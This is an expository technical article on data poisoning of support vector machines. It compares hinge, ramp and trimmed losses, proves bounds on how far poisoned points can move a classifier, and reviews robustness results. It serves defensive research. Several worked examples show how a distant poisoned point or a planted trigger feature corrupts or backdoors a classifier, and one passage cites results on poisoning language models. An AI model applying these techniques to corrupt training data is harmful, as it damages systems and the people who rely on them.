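# Bounded loss functions such as the ramp loss as a defence against data poisoning, and the cost of optimising them

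## Support vector machines, poisoning and the idea of a capped loss

A support vector machine (SVM) learns from labelled examples to sort objects into two classes. Engineers use it to detect spam, malicious files and network intrusions, where some of the examples may come from the people the classifier is meant to catch. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to damage the model. The standard SVM is vulnerable because its penalty on a badly misclassified example has no upper limit, so one misplaced example can outweigh many good ones. The ramp loss caps that penalty, but it turns an easy optimisation problem into a hard one, so training takes more computation.

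### The SVM objective

A training example is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of numbers (the features) and y is a label, +1 or −1. A linear SVM computes f(x) = w·x + b and takes the sign of the result as its prediction. The vector w holds one weight per feature, and b shifts the boundary between the classes. The margin score is the label times the output, m = y f(x). A positive score means the example is classified correctly, and a score of 1 or more means it is also not close to the boundary.

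Training looks for the w and b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ)

where the sum runs over all training examples. The term max(0, 1 − m) is the hinge loss, which charges an example for falling short of a margin score of 1. The squared norm of w accounts for the "margin" in the method's vocabulary: the gap between the surfaces f(x) = 1 and f(x) = −1 has width 2/‖w‖, so small weights mean a wide gap. The constant C sets the exchange rate between a wide gap and few violations.

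The form of the solution matters for security. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that the best w is a weighted sum of the training examples, Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with every coefficient αᵢ between 0 and C. Examples with a margin score above 1 get a coefficient of 0, those that violate the margin get C, and those with a score of exactly 1 can get any value in the range. The examples with nonzero coefficients are the support vectors. A violating example therefore adds C times its feature vector to w, with the sign of its label. Since C is the same for every example, one that is twenty times as far from the origin adds twenty times as much. Statisticians call the extra influence of remote points leverage.

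Many classes cannot be separated by a flat boundary, and for these the SVM uses a kernel. This amounts to mapping every example into a space with more dimensions and finding a flat boundary there, which corresponds to a curved one in the original space. Training needs only the inner products between pairs of mapped examples, and a kernel function k(x, x′) gives these without computing the mapping. With the linear kernel, k is the ordinary inner product and grows with distance from the origin. The widely used radial basis function (RBF) kernel is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where the positive constant γ sets its width. It never exceeds 1, and an example far from all others has almost no effect on the output near them. The choice of kernel therefore partly determines how much an attacker can gain by moving a point far away.

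### Who can poison, and with what

Poisoning happens during training, unlike evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and disguises the input it classifies.

Attackers can often get access to training data easily. Anyone with an email account can send messages to a filter that learns from incoming mail, and Biggio and colleagues name classifiers that operators retrain on data collected in service as likely targets. For data collected from the web, *SAGE* (2026) cites a demonstration that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of a collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that its index still pointed to. A small share may be enough, at least for some models. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of malicious documents an attack needs hardly changes with the size of the dataset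 (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

Attackers also differ in what they can change in the data, and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts attacks by whether they alter labels, features or both. A label flip gives an example the wrong class without changing its features. A clean-label attack alters the features but keeps a label that still looks right, which makes it harder to spot by inspection. An attacker who controls both can fabricate entire examples.

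*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes an adversary who may modify a limited number of examples within fixed bounds from one who may replace examples with anything. The second adversary includes the first as a special case, so a defence that works against bounded changes may fail against arbitrary replacements.

Two threat models from work on SVMs and other linear classifiers differ widely in what the attacker knows and can do. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) assumes an attacker who can only flip labels, does not know the victim's loss function, and wants one chosen test point to receive a chosen label. Biggio and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training set, the features and the learning algorithm, and who wants to cause as many errors as possible on untouched test data. This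 attacker adds new points one at a time, choosing their label and setting each feature to any value between a lower and an upper limit. In their experiments on handwritten digits, one such point could raise the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. They acknowledge that the attacker's control of the label is a weak assumption. In spam filtering, where users label the mail, a spammer can send any message but cannot guarantee that it enters the training set under the wrong label.

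### The hinge loss and the ramp loss

Below a margin score of 1, the hinge loss rises by one unit for every unit that the score falls, without end. Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, blame this for the SVM's fragility, since the worst-classified examples have the most say in where the boundary goes. The ramp loss follows the hinge loss down to some score s and stays flat from there on:

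R(m) = min(1 − s, max(0, 1 − m)), with s at most 0.

The loss is capped at 1 − s, and the value of the cap varies between papers. Kanamori and colleagues describe a ramp loss with a cap of 1 (s = 0), as do Zhang, Xiu and Qi in *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026). J. Paul Brooks chose a cap of 2 (s = −1) in *Support vector machines with the ramp loss and the hard margin loss* (2011), and Hess and Brooks kept it in *The Support Vector Machine and Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2015).

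| Margin score m | Position of the example | Hinge loss | Ramp loss, s = 0 (cap 1) | Ramp loss, s = −1 (cap 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | correct, outside the margin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | correct, inside the margin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | on the boundary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | misclassified | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| −20 | badly misclassified | 21 | 1 | 2 |

At m = −20 the hinge loss is as large as the combined loss of twenty-one examples lying exactly on the boundary. A cap of 1 reduces it to the loss of one such example. The row for m = −1 shows less benefit. Flipping a label reverses the sign of the margin score, so a correctly labelled example with a score of 1 becomes a poisoned one with a score of −1. Its hinge loss is 2, so a cap of 2 does not reduce it. The cap helps most against an attacker who can move features a long way, and least against one who can only relabel points close to the boundary.

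The effect of the cap also depends on C. One example can add at most C(1 − s) to the objective, so a poisoned point may add as much under a low cap with a large C as under a high cap with a small C.

The flat part of the curve caps an example's loss and also removes its influence on the solution, because once the example's score has dropped below s, a small change in w no longer changes its loss. In *Trading Convexity for Scalability*, Collobert, Sinz and colleagues (2006) used the conditions that a minimum must satisfy to show that examples with scores below s do not become support vectors. *Safe Sample Screening for Robust Support Vector Machine* (2019) makes the more cautious claim that a noisy example can have no more influence than any other misclassified one.

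### Ten honest points and one poisoned one

A small example shows how the cap protects against poisoning and how it can fail. The classifier has one feature and b = 0, so f(x) = wx, and C = 1. Ten clean examples lie at x = 1 with the label +1, and any positive w classifies them correctly. An attacker adds one example at x = 20 with the label −1.

With the hinge loss, the objective is

½w² + 10 max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 + 20w).

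For w between −0.05 and 1, raising w lowers the honest examples' total loss at a rate of 10 and raises the poisoned example's loss at a rate of 20. The minimum is therefore at w = −0.05, where all ten honest examples are on the wrong side. The poisoned example has this effect because its large feature value gives it leverage. If a limit on the feature had kept the attacker below x = 10, the best w would have stayed positive even with the hinge loss.

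With the ramp loss at s = 0, the objective reaches its minimum of 1.5 at w = 1. There, the honest examples have zero loss, and the poisoned one has a margin score of −20 and a loss of 1. The attacker would now need ten copies of the poisoned example, rather than one, to make a negative w the better solution.

But the bad solution, w = −0.05, is still a local minimum. The capped objective is about 10.001 there, compared with 11 at w = 0, and it rises in both directions. A solver that starts at −0.05 and searches only nearby will therefore stop. At that point the classifier fits the poisoned example perfectly, while the ten clean ones have scores below s and no influence on the solver. The cap discounts examples that the current classifier gets badly wrong, and if poisoning produced that classifier, those may be the clean examples. This starting point is plausible, since −0.05 is the ordinary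 hinge-loss solution, and Collobert and colleagues began some of their ramp-loss training runs from that kind of solution.

### Convexity and what it buys

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The hinge loss is convex. The ramp loss with s = 0 is not, because it is 1 at m = −1 and 0 at m = 1, so the line between those points has a height of 0.5 at m = 0, where the loss is 1. The ramp loss with s = −1 is not convex either, since the line between its points at m = −3 and m = 1 has a height of 1 at m = −1, where the loss is 2. Adding the squared norm of w, which is convex, does not make the objective convex, because a smooth term cannot cancel the sharp bend at m = s.

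Collobert and colleagues wrote the ramp loss as one hinge minus another:

R(m) = max(0, 1 − m) − max(0, s − m).

Between s and 1 the second hinge is zero, so the loss equals the first hinge. Below s both hinges rise at the same rate as m decreases, so their difference stays at 1 − s. With s = 0 and m = −20, for example, the two terms are 21 and 20, and the loss is 1. Only the subtracted hinge makes the loss non-convex, and local solvers such as the concave-convex procedure use this split.

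In a convex problem every local minimum is also a global one, so a solver can start anywhere and move downhill until it can go no lower. The eleven-point example has one valley under the hinge loss but two under the ramp loss, and a solver that stops at the bottom of the shallower one can't detect the other from there.

Convexity also lets a solver prove that its solution is optimal. The hinge-loss SVM has a dual problem, and any feasible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the lowest possible objective value. The difference between this bound and the current objective value is an upper limit on the optimality gap, the amount by which the current solution could still improve. For the hinge loss, the best such bound equals the lowest objective value. Zhang and colleagues know of no well-established dual for the ramp-loss SVM, so a solver could find the global minimiser and have no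 quick way to prove it.

Convex losses are also easier to optimise in practice. Collobert and colleagues contrast the standard SVM algorithm, which finds the solution efficiently and reliably, with gradient methods for non-convex problems, which often have settings that need careful tuning.

### The trade-off as posed in 2014

Researchers first capped the loss to improve accuracy, speed and resistance to outliers, rather than for security. Shen, Tseng and colleagues (2003), in *On ψ-learning*, started from the errors that a classifier makes on new data and argued that a large margin is not an adequate guide when the classes overlap. Their method outperformed the SVM in simulations and on breast cancer classification. Collobert and colleagues flattened the hinge loss to make SVMs faster. With the hinge loss, every misclassified training example becomes a support vector, and support vectors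 slow down both training and prediction. Flattening the loss reduces their number. Collobert and colleagues were less enthusiastic about the accuracy benefit, noting that later theory had given the ordinary SVM comparable convergence rates under similar assumptions. Brooks wanted classifiers that withstand outliers.

However, good results on accidental contamination do not automatically carry over to poisoning, because an attacker who knows the loss function can look for poisoning points on which the cap has little effect.

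After their poisoning experiments, all of which used the hinge loss, Biggio and colleagues suggested studying the same kind of attack under bounded losses such as the ramp loss, because these are designed to limit the effect of any single point, whether or not an attacker placed it. They noted that a bounded loss makes the training problem non-convex and therefore more demanding to compute, which they called "another trade-off between computational complexity of the learning algorithm and security". They did not test the idea, and their conclusion asked for both experiments and theory. It also mentioned that bounded kernels such as the RBF kernel, or bounded feature values, have a similar effect with less computation. The eleven-point example is consistent with what they said about feature values.

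*Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* (2025) still warns that non-convex replacements for the hinge loss can increase computing time prohibitively, and *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (2026) likewise describes bounded losses as more robust but harder to optimise. In *Trading Convexity for Scalability*, however, Collobert and colleagues trained ramp-loss SVMs faster than ordinary ones. These findings are compatible because Collobert and colleagues settled for a local minimum, whereas Brooks sought the global minimum, a problem that is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance of it efficiently. A local minimum is enough for a defender only if it still offers the protection for which the cap was introduced, and in the eleven-point example one local minimum offers none.

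## Proofs about how far poisoned points can move the classifier

### The pull of one point

How far a poisoned point moves the classifier depends on how fast its loss changes with w, and only indirectly on how large the loss is. While the margin score m = y(w·x + b) is below 1, the hinge loss falls by one unit for every unit that m rises. Moving w in the direction of yx raises m fastest, and the point's share of the objective then falls at a rate of C‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the feature vector. This rate is the point's pull on w, and it is the same at m = −1,000 as at m = 0.9.

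With the ramp loss, the pull is also C‖x‖ when the score m is between s and 1, but it is zero when m is below s. *Safe Sample Screening for Robust Support Vector Machine* derives coefficients consistent with this. In a kernel SVM, ‖x‖ is replaced by the length of the mapped example, √(k(x, x)). With the RBF kernel, this length is 1 for every x, so no point's pull can exceed C.

The term ½‖w‖² pulls w towards zero with strength ‖w‖, and a solver stops where all the pulls cancel. The eleven-point example had ten clean points at yx = 1, one poisoned point at yx = −20, b = 0 and C = 1. The points' pulls on w are as follows, with positive numbers increasing w.

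| Range of w | Hinge: ten clean points | Hinge: poisoned point | Ramp, s = 0: ten clean points | Ramp, s = 0: poisoned point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.05 | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 to 0 | +10 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| 0 to 1 | +10 | −20 | +10 | 0 |
| above 1 | 0 | −20 | 0 | 0 |

Under the hinge loss, the poisoned point pulls harder than the ten clean ones until w falls to −0.05, where the poisoned point's margin score is exactly 1. Balancing the pulls there gives −0.05 = 10 − 20α, so its coefficient α is about 0.50. The poisoned point therefore uses about half of its available pull, and it could have kept w negative against nineteen clean points.

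Under the ramp loss, the two groups never contribute to the gradient at the same time, so the sign of the starting w decides whether a solver that only moves downhill reaches the good minimum at w = 1 or the bad one at w = −0.05. With a cap of 2 (s = −1), the poisoned point contributes until its score drops below −1, at w = 0.05, so slightly more starting points lead to the bad minimum.

Fixing b at 0 simplifies the arithmetic, but the failure also occurs when training can choose b freely. Suppose five of the clean points lie at x = 1 with label +1 and five at x = −1 with label −1. With the same poisoned point, the hinge solution is w = 0 and b = −1, which classifies every input as −1.

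### Distance and numbers

An attacker can increase the total pull by moving a point further out or by adding more points, but the cap limits only the effect of distance. We can see this by replacing the single poisoned point with k points, all at yx = −a.

Under the hinge loss, the clean points contribute a slope of magnitude 10 near w = 0 and the poisoned points contribute ka in the opposite direction, so the best w is negative when ka exceeds 10. Under the ramp loss with s = 0, the best w depends on which of two local minima has the lower objective. At w = 1 the objective is 0.5 + k, because each poisoned point adds 1 wherever it lies. At w = −1/a it is 10 + 1/(2a²), because each clean point adds 1 and the poisoned ones add nothing. The distance a has almost no effect on this comparison. The table gives the smallest number of poisoned points that makes the best w negative.

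| Distance a of the poisoned points | Hinge loss | Ramp loss, cap 2 | Ramp loss, cap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

In the row for a = 1, where the poisoned points look like clean points with flipped labels, all three losses fail only when k exceeds 10. The cap does not help there, because poisoned points without leverage must outnumber the clean ones to defeat any of the losses. At long distances, an attacker needs about half as many points against a cap of 2 as against a cap of 1.

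The cap of 1 also has a drawback in the row for a = 1. The hinge loss has a single minimum, which stays at w = 1 until k reaches 10. The ramp loss with cap 1 has a second local minimum at w = −1 as soon as the attacker adds one point. A local solver that starts from a negative w will therefore misclassify all ten clean points because of one flipped label, which would not happen with the hinge loss. A cap of 2 avoids the second minimum, because no score is below −1 while w lies between −1 and 1, so the ramp loss is identical to the hinge loss in that range.

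### A bound for any attack

The example suggests that, in general, the damage under a capped loss grows with the number of poisoned points but does not depend on where they lie. A short proof confirms this if the damage is measured by the training objective on the clean data.

Let G(w) be the ramp-loss objective on the clean points alone, with b included in w to save a symbol. The attacker adds k points, and their losses, multiplied by C, add up to P(w). The solver sees only the sum F(w) = G(w) + P(w). Let w\* be the best solution for the clean data, and let ŵ be the solution that the solver returns, with an optimality gap of d, so that F(ŵ) is at most d above the lowest value of F. Then

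G(ŵ) ≤ F(ŵ) ≤ min F + d ≤ F(w\*) + d ≤ G(w\*) + Ck(1 − s) + d.

The first inequality holds because losses are never negative, and the second is the definition of d. The third holds because the minimum of F cannot exceed its value at w\*. The last holds because the loss is capped, so each of the k poisoned points adds at most C(1 − s) at w\*. The clean-data objective therefore exceeds its optimum by at most Ck(1 − s) + d.

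The proof makes no assumption about the features, the kernel or the distribution of the data. It also holds against an attacker who knows the whole training set and the solver, because it covers any choice of the k points.

In the eleven-point example with s = 0, the minimum of the clean-data objective is 0.5. An exact solver returns w = 1, and the poisoned point does no harm. A solver stuck at w = −0.05 has a gap d of 8.501, so the bound on the excess is 9.501. The clean-data objective there is 10.001, so the actual excess equals the bound, and about 90% of it comes from d. A cap of 1 therefore gives a defender little protection if the solver cannot keep d small, and a solver that doesn't report its gap gives no guarantee of this kind.

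Such a defender can still check the objective value reached on the poisoned data, which is an upper bound on the clean-data objective because G(ŵ) ≤ F(ŵ). A low value is therefore reassuring even when the gap is unknown, but a high value is ambiguous because it may reflect a bad local minimum or overlapping classes.

If the attacker replaces k of the original n points instead of adding new ones, the excess on the original data can be up to twice as large, 2Ck(1 − s) + d. The solver no longer sees the removed points, so the loss on each of them can also rise by up to C(1 − s). The same bound covers flipped labels, since a flip removes a correctly labelled point and adds a mislabelled one. Divided by Cn, with a cap of 1 and an exact solver, the bound is twice the share of replaced points. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, cite results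 from learning theory that the test error under adversarial label noise is at least twice the share of flipped labels. The bound for the capped loss therefore grows at the same rate as this lower limit.

### Where the proof fails for the hinge loss

With the hinge loss, the first three inequalities still hold, and d is no longer a concern because the problem is convex. The last inequality fails because a poisoned point at distance r on the wrong side of w\*'s boundary has a hinge loss of 1 + r‖w\*‖, and the attacker can make r arbitrarily large.

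The example shows that no bound in terms of C and k alone can exist, which the failed proof does not establish by itself. With n clean points at yx = 1 instead of ten, and one poisoned point at a distance well beyond n, the best w is slightly negative. All n clean points then have a loss just above 1, and the clean-data objective exceeds its optimum by about n − 0.5. One poisoned point can therefore outweigh any number of clean ones if the features can take large enough values.

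The harm is still limited. At w = 0 and b = 0 every point has a hinge loss of 1, so the minimum of F is at most C(n + k), and G(ŵ) cannot exceed this either. For the same reason, ‖ŵ‖² is at most 2C(n + k). A distant poisoned point can therefore make a hinge-loss SVM about as useless as one whose weights are all zero, but it cannot push the weights to infinity.

If no feature vector is longer than B, the hinge loss again has a bound that grows with k, Ck(1 + B‖w\*‖ + |b\*|). This bound weakens as B grows. With 784 features between 0 and 1, as in a small greyscale image, B is 28, and the guarantee can be far weaker than for a ramp loss capped at 1. Rescaling the features to make B smaller may not help, since the SVM's weights can grow to compensate.

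### From the clean objective to test error

Since s is at most 0, a misclassified point has a ramp loss of at least 1 and adds at least C to the objective. The number of misclassified clean training points is therefore at most G(ŵ)/C. Suppose there are 1,000 clean points, C = 1, the best clean-data objective is 60, and an attacker adds 30 points. With a cap of 1 and an exact solver, the clean-data objective is at most 90, so the classifier gets at most 90 clean points wrong. With a cap of 2 and the same optimum, the limit rises to 120. If the solver stops with a gap of 100, the limits are 190 for a cap of 1 and 220 for a cap of 2.

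A defender cares about errors on new data. For a ramp loss capped at 1, Huang, Shi and Suykens prove in *Ramp Loss Linear Programming Support Vector Machine* that the classifier with the lowest possible error rate also has the lowest possible expected ramp loss. They also prove that, for any distribution of the data, a classifier's excess error rate is at most its excess expected ramp loss. A classifier with a low expected ramp loss on clean data therefore also has a low error rate. Bounding that expected loss from the average loss on the clean training points requires a separate argument about sample size and the richness of the set of classifiers. The bound on G(ŵ) helps here because it also limits ‖ŵ‖, and many such arguments require small weights.

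Even then, the result concerns an average, so it doesn't rule out an attacker concentrating all the additional loss on one kind of input, such as the messages of a single sender. It also doesn't cover inputs unlike any of the clean data, and the cap can fail completely on those. This happens in the example if every point gets a second feature, equal to 0 for all ten clean points, and the attacker adds one point with features (1, 20) and label −1. Under both the hinge loss and the ramp loss with s = 0, the best solution is then w = (1, −0.1). It classifies all clean points correctly, and their objective rises by only 0.005. But a positive example whose second feature is 20 now gets an output of 1 − 2 = −1 and is misclassified, so the attacker has planted a trigger, usually called a backdoor.

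The cap has no effect on this attack because it reduces the loss of badly fitted points, and the classifier fits this poisoned point perfectly with almost no increase in the rest of the objective. A better solver does not help either, because the solution with the backdoor is the global minimiser of the ramp objective, with a value of 0.505. The harmless solution at w = (1, 0) is only a local minimum, with a value of 1.5.

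### Is one point's influence bounded or unbounded?

Yu, Yang and colleagues wrote in *Relaxed Clipping* (2010) that every non-constant convex loss is unboundedly sensitive to a single outlier. This appears to contradict *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004), which derived bounds on the influence of single points for convex methods, including support vector machines, and called many of these methods robust. Taken without qualification, the first claim implies that an SVM needs a non-convex loss to be secure, while the second suggests that the hinge loss might be enough.

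Yu and colleagues' point is easiest to see in regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Suppose ten observations have x = 1 and y = 1, and the model predicts wx, with the absolute error as its loss. An attacker adds one observation with x = 20 and y = 20M. As w changes, the loss on the attacker's observation changes at a rate of 20, while the total loss on the other ten changes at a rate of 10, so the best w is exactly M. Since the attacker can choose any M, a single observation can move the model arbitrarily far, even though the loss is convex and grows only linearly.

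Adding the regularisation term ½w² pulls w back towards zero with a strength of w, so w stops at 10 however large M is. But this limit depends on the attacker's x. In general, w stops at x − 10, so an attacker who can increase x without limit can still move w without limit. Preventing this also requires a bounded kernel, which limits the length of every mapped example.

Christmann and Steinwart's 2004 result requires a bounded and continuous kernel and a loss with two bounded derivatives, according to *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression* (Christmann and Van Messem, 2008). Yu and colleagues cite the 2004 work for the remark that limits on the data can reduce the sensitivity, but they explicitly exclude such limits from their own analysis because outliers in practice may be arbitrarily large.

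Their remark understates the result, however, because the RBF kernel is bounded on the whole feature space, so the raw features need no limit. The claim by Yu and colleagues holds for linear models with unbounded features, if sensitivity means harm to the fit whether or not the weights grow, but it does not hold for every regularised kernel SVM.

Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, illustrate the role of the kernel with simulated data. They generated 101 observations along a straight line, with x between −5 and 5, and then added up to three observations at x = 100 and y = 0. With a linear kernel, the added points changed the fitted line considerably. With an RBF kernel and the same loss, the predictions remained stable. But Christmann and Steinwart warn that one cannot expect robust predictions in regions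 with few or no training points, where a single added point may have a large effect if the kernel is flexible enough. The backdoor example relies on such a region.

### How far a bounded kernel lets the solution move

A direct argument shows how regularisation and a bounded kernel limit the effect of poisoning on a hinge-loss SVM without the offset b. Let f₀ be the solution on the clean data and f₁ the solution after the attacker adds one point, and let r be the distance between them, measured like ‖w‖ in the space of mapped examples. Because the objective contains ½‖w‖², its value at a distance r from its minimiser is at least ½r² above the minimum. Going from f₀ to f₁ thus raises the clean objective by at least ½r², and going from f₁ back to f₀ raises the poisoned objective by at least ½r². Adding the two cancels the clean losses, and leaves

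C × (loss of the poisoned point at f₀ − its loss at f₁) ≥ r².

If adding a poisoned point x moves the classifier a distance r, the margin score at x changes by at most r√k(x, x), and the hinge loss changes by no more than the score does. Hence r² ≤ Cr√k(x, x), so the point can move the classifier by at most C√k(x, x).

With k poisoned points and the RBF kernel, the solution and the classifier's output at any input each move by at most Ck. If C = 0.1, reversing a prediction with an output of 1.5 takes at least 15 poisoned points. The bound also helps a defender who sees only the poisoned classifier, because wherever the absolute value of its output exceeds Ck, the clean classifier would have made the same prediction.

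The ramp loss has no guarantee of this form, because the proof needs convexity. For the points at yx = −1 in the earlier table, the hinge solution goes from w = 1 to 0 to −1 as k goes from 9 to 10 to 11, moving by exactly C‖x‖ = 1 each time. The global minimiser of the ramp objective with cap 1 jumps from 1 at k = 9 to −1 at k = 11, with the two values tied at k = 10. Yu and colleagues consider it clear that clipping each loss at 1 bounds the influence of any one example on the result. That is correct for the clean-data objective, but the solution can jump when the attacker adds a single point.

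For small attacks, a bounded kernel can give a stronger guarantee than the cap. By the argument above, k poisoned points raise the clean hinge objective by at most ½(Ck)² under the RBF kernel. For an exactly solved ramp-loss SVM with cap 1, the corresponding limit is Ck, measured on its own clean objective. The hinge loss therefore has the smaller limit when Ck is below 2. The hinge loss also needs no search for a global minimum. The cap is better when C or k is large, or when the kernel is linear and the features are not tightly bounded.

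The hinge loss has a bounded influence function, but Huang and colleagues note that an outlier can still have a very large effect. The Ck limit explains this, since a defender who sets C to 100 allows one poisoned point to change an output by up to 100.

### What an influence function measures

The influence function, the main tool of Christmann and Steinwart, measures something other than the effect of an attack. Let T(P) be the solution that a method would learn from a data distribution P. Move a share ε of the probability to a single point z, and call the result P_ε. The influence function is the limit of

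(T(P_ε) − T(P)) / ε

as ε goes to zero. It gives the rate at which the solution starts to move when a vanishingly small share of the data lies at z. If it is bounded over all z, no location has an extreme effect at that scale.

The order of choices matters because an attacker controls a fixed share of the data and then chooses the poisoned location z. In the one-feature example, suppose all the clean data lie at yx = 1 and the regularisation is as strong as with eleven points. If the poisoned location is yx = −20, any share below about 4.3% leaves the hinge solution exactly at w = 1. This threshold is lower for more distant locations but never zero, so the influence function is zero at every poisoned location, even though the kernel is linear. Yet for any fixed share, the attacker can make w negative by choosing a distant enough location. With a share of 0.1%, a distance above 999 is sufficient.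 A bounded influence function alone is therefore no defence against poisoning.

Christmann and Steinwart also studied two measures that are closer to an attack. The sensitivity curve is the effect of adding one point to a finite sample, multiplied by the sample size, and the maxbias is the largest displacement that a given share of bad data can cause. In their 2007 regression paper, they bound the sensitivity curve by 2κL/λ when training minimises the average loss plus λ‖f‖². Here κ is the largest value of √k(x, x) and L is the steepest slope of the loss. This result covers convex losses with kinks, as long as their slope is bounded and they depend only on the difference between the observed and predicted values.

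The 2004 conditions, as Christmann and Van Messem state them, exclude the hinge loss because it has a kink at m = 1. *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* (2019) restates the smoothness conditions and notes as a drawback that smooth losses lack the simple quadratic training problem that the hinge loss offers. Hable and Christmann (2009), in *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines*, proved a robustness result that covers the hinge loss. They call a method qualitatively robust if a small change in the data distribution causes only a small change in the distribution of the learned solutions, whatever the sample size. Small errors in many points and large errors in a few both count as small changes. Hinge-loss SVMs have this property if the kernel is bounded and continuous and λ is fixed. The RBF kernel meets the kernel condition for any features, while polynomial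 kernels meet it only if the features are bounded.

Hable and Christmann also proved that, under very mild conditions, robustness fails if λ shrinks to zero as the sample grows instead of staying fixed. They prove this for regression and state that a similar proof works for two classes. The objective with C corresponds to λ = 1/(2Cn), so keeping C constant while collecting more data makes λ shrink toward zero.

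If an attacker controls 1% of the training data for an SVM with an RBF kernel, the Ck limit depends on whether λ or C is held fixed as the sample grows. With λ fixed at 0.05, C is 10/n and k is n/100, so outputs change by at most 0.1 at every sample size. With C fixed at 1, the limit rises from 1 for a sample of 100 to 100 for a sample of 10,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. However, a fixed λ is not covered by any proof known to Hable and Christmann that an SVM approaches the best possible classifier with enough data, because those proofs all let λ go to zero.

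Xiao and colleagues brought these results into research on poisoning. They say that a bounded influence function gives some robustness to small perturbations of the training data, and so may be desirable for security. This reading is fair if "small" refers to the total weight Ck of the poisoned points and the kernel is bounded.

Christmann and Steinwart attribute the remaining fragility to averaging. Training minimises the mean loss, which a tiny share of extreme values can make arbitrarily large. The ramp loss keeps the mean but limits the size of the losses being averaged. In 2007 they proposed instead replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out a fixed share of the largest losses. They conjectured that this would make the method more robust but training less efficient.

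## Proofs about the share of bad data a trimmed SVM can bear

### The breakdown point

The median is the extreme case of a trimmed mean, because it drops everything except the middle of the sample. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, whose mean and median are both 3. If an attacker replaces the 5 with a million, the mean jumps to 200,002 and the median stays at 3. If the attacker also replaces the 4, the median must still lie between 1 and 3. By replacing a third number, the attacker can set the median to any value.

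The finite-sample breakdown point is the largest share of a dataset that an attacker can replace with arbitrary values while the estimate stays within some fixed bound. For the median of n numbers it is ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋/n, which is 2/5 when n = 5 and approaches one half in large samples. For the mean it is zero. Some authors instead report the smallest share that breaks the estimate, which is larger by one data point, or 1/n for the mean. Unlike the influence function, the breakdown point deals with a fixed share of bad data that the attacker can place anywhere.

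### A price or a quota

An SVM can trim too. Give each training point a switch η, equal to 1 if the point counts and 0 if it does not. The ramp loss already contains such a switch. For a point with hinge loss h, it equals

min over η in {0, 1} of ηh + (1 − η)(1 − s),

so the solver either pays the hinge loss or switches the point off at a flat price of 1 − s. The number of points it switches off depends on the data. Trimming abolishes the price and fixes a quota instead: the solver may switch off a share μ of the points for nothing, and no more than that. It picks the worst-fitting ones, because dropping those lowers the objective most.

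If a global minimiser of the ramp objective switches off k points, it is also a global minimiser of the trimmed hinge objective with a quota of k, since any better solution within that quota would also lower the ramp objective. The converse is not always true, because for some quotas no penalty per switched-off point makes the ramp objective switch off exactly that many. In practice the defender has to guess either the penalty for a bad point or the number of bad points.

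### The robust (ν, μ)-SVM

Kanamori and colleagues built their trimmed SVM on a variant of the standard one called the ν-SVM, which yields the same classifiers when the user matches its parameter ν to C. With n training points and margin scores mᵢ, it minimises

½‖w‖² − (ν − μ)ρ + (1/n) Σᵢ ηᵢ max(0, ρ − mᵢ)

over w, b, ρ and the switches, of which at most μn may be 0. The parameters satisfy 0 < μ < ν < 1. The threshold ρ takes the place of the 1 in the hinge loss, and training chooses its value.

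The points can be ranked from the lowest margin score to the highest. For a given classifier, the best choice of ρ and the switches then reduces the objective to ½‖w‖² minus 1/n times the sum of the scores ranked from μn + 1 to νn. With 200 points, μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.5, the sum leaves out the 20 lowest scores and the 100 highest, and includes the 80 in between. The difference ν − μ is also a lower limit on the share of points that become support vectors.

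The (ν, μ)-SVM problem has a geometric form. The convex hull of a class is the region made up of all weighted averages of its points. The (ν, μ)-SVM uses a shrunken hull, in which no point may carry more than 2/((ν − μ)n) of the weight. Every average must therefore include at least (ν − μ)n/2 points, which keeps the hull from reaching isolated extreme points. For any fixed set of deleted points, w is parallel to the shortest line between the two shrunken hulls, and the length of w is (ν − μ)/2 times the distance between them. Trimming then amounts to deleting the μn points whose removal moves the hulls furthest apart.

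Suppose that 100 positive points lie at x = 1 and 100 negative ones at x = −1, with ν = 0.3 and no trimming. No point can carry more than 1/30 of its class's weight. An attacker moves one positive point to x = −59. Its average with 29 clean positive points is (29 − 59)/30 = −1, so the positive hull touches the negative one. The distance between the hulls is then zero, so w is zero and the classifier gives every input the same output. With μ = 0.005 the solver can delete one point, and deleting the poisoned one restores a distance of 2.

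### The theorem

Let r be the share of the smaller class in the clean data, and let μ be below r/2. Kanamori and colleagues prove that w stays bounded under every replacement of μn points if and only if

ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ).

They conclude that the breakdown point of w is exactly μ when the inequality holds and less than μ when it fails.

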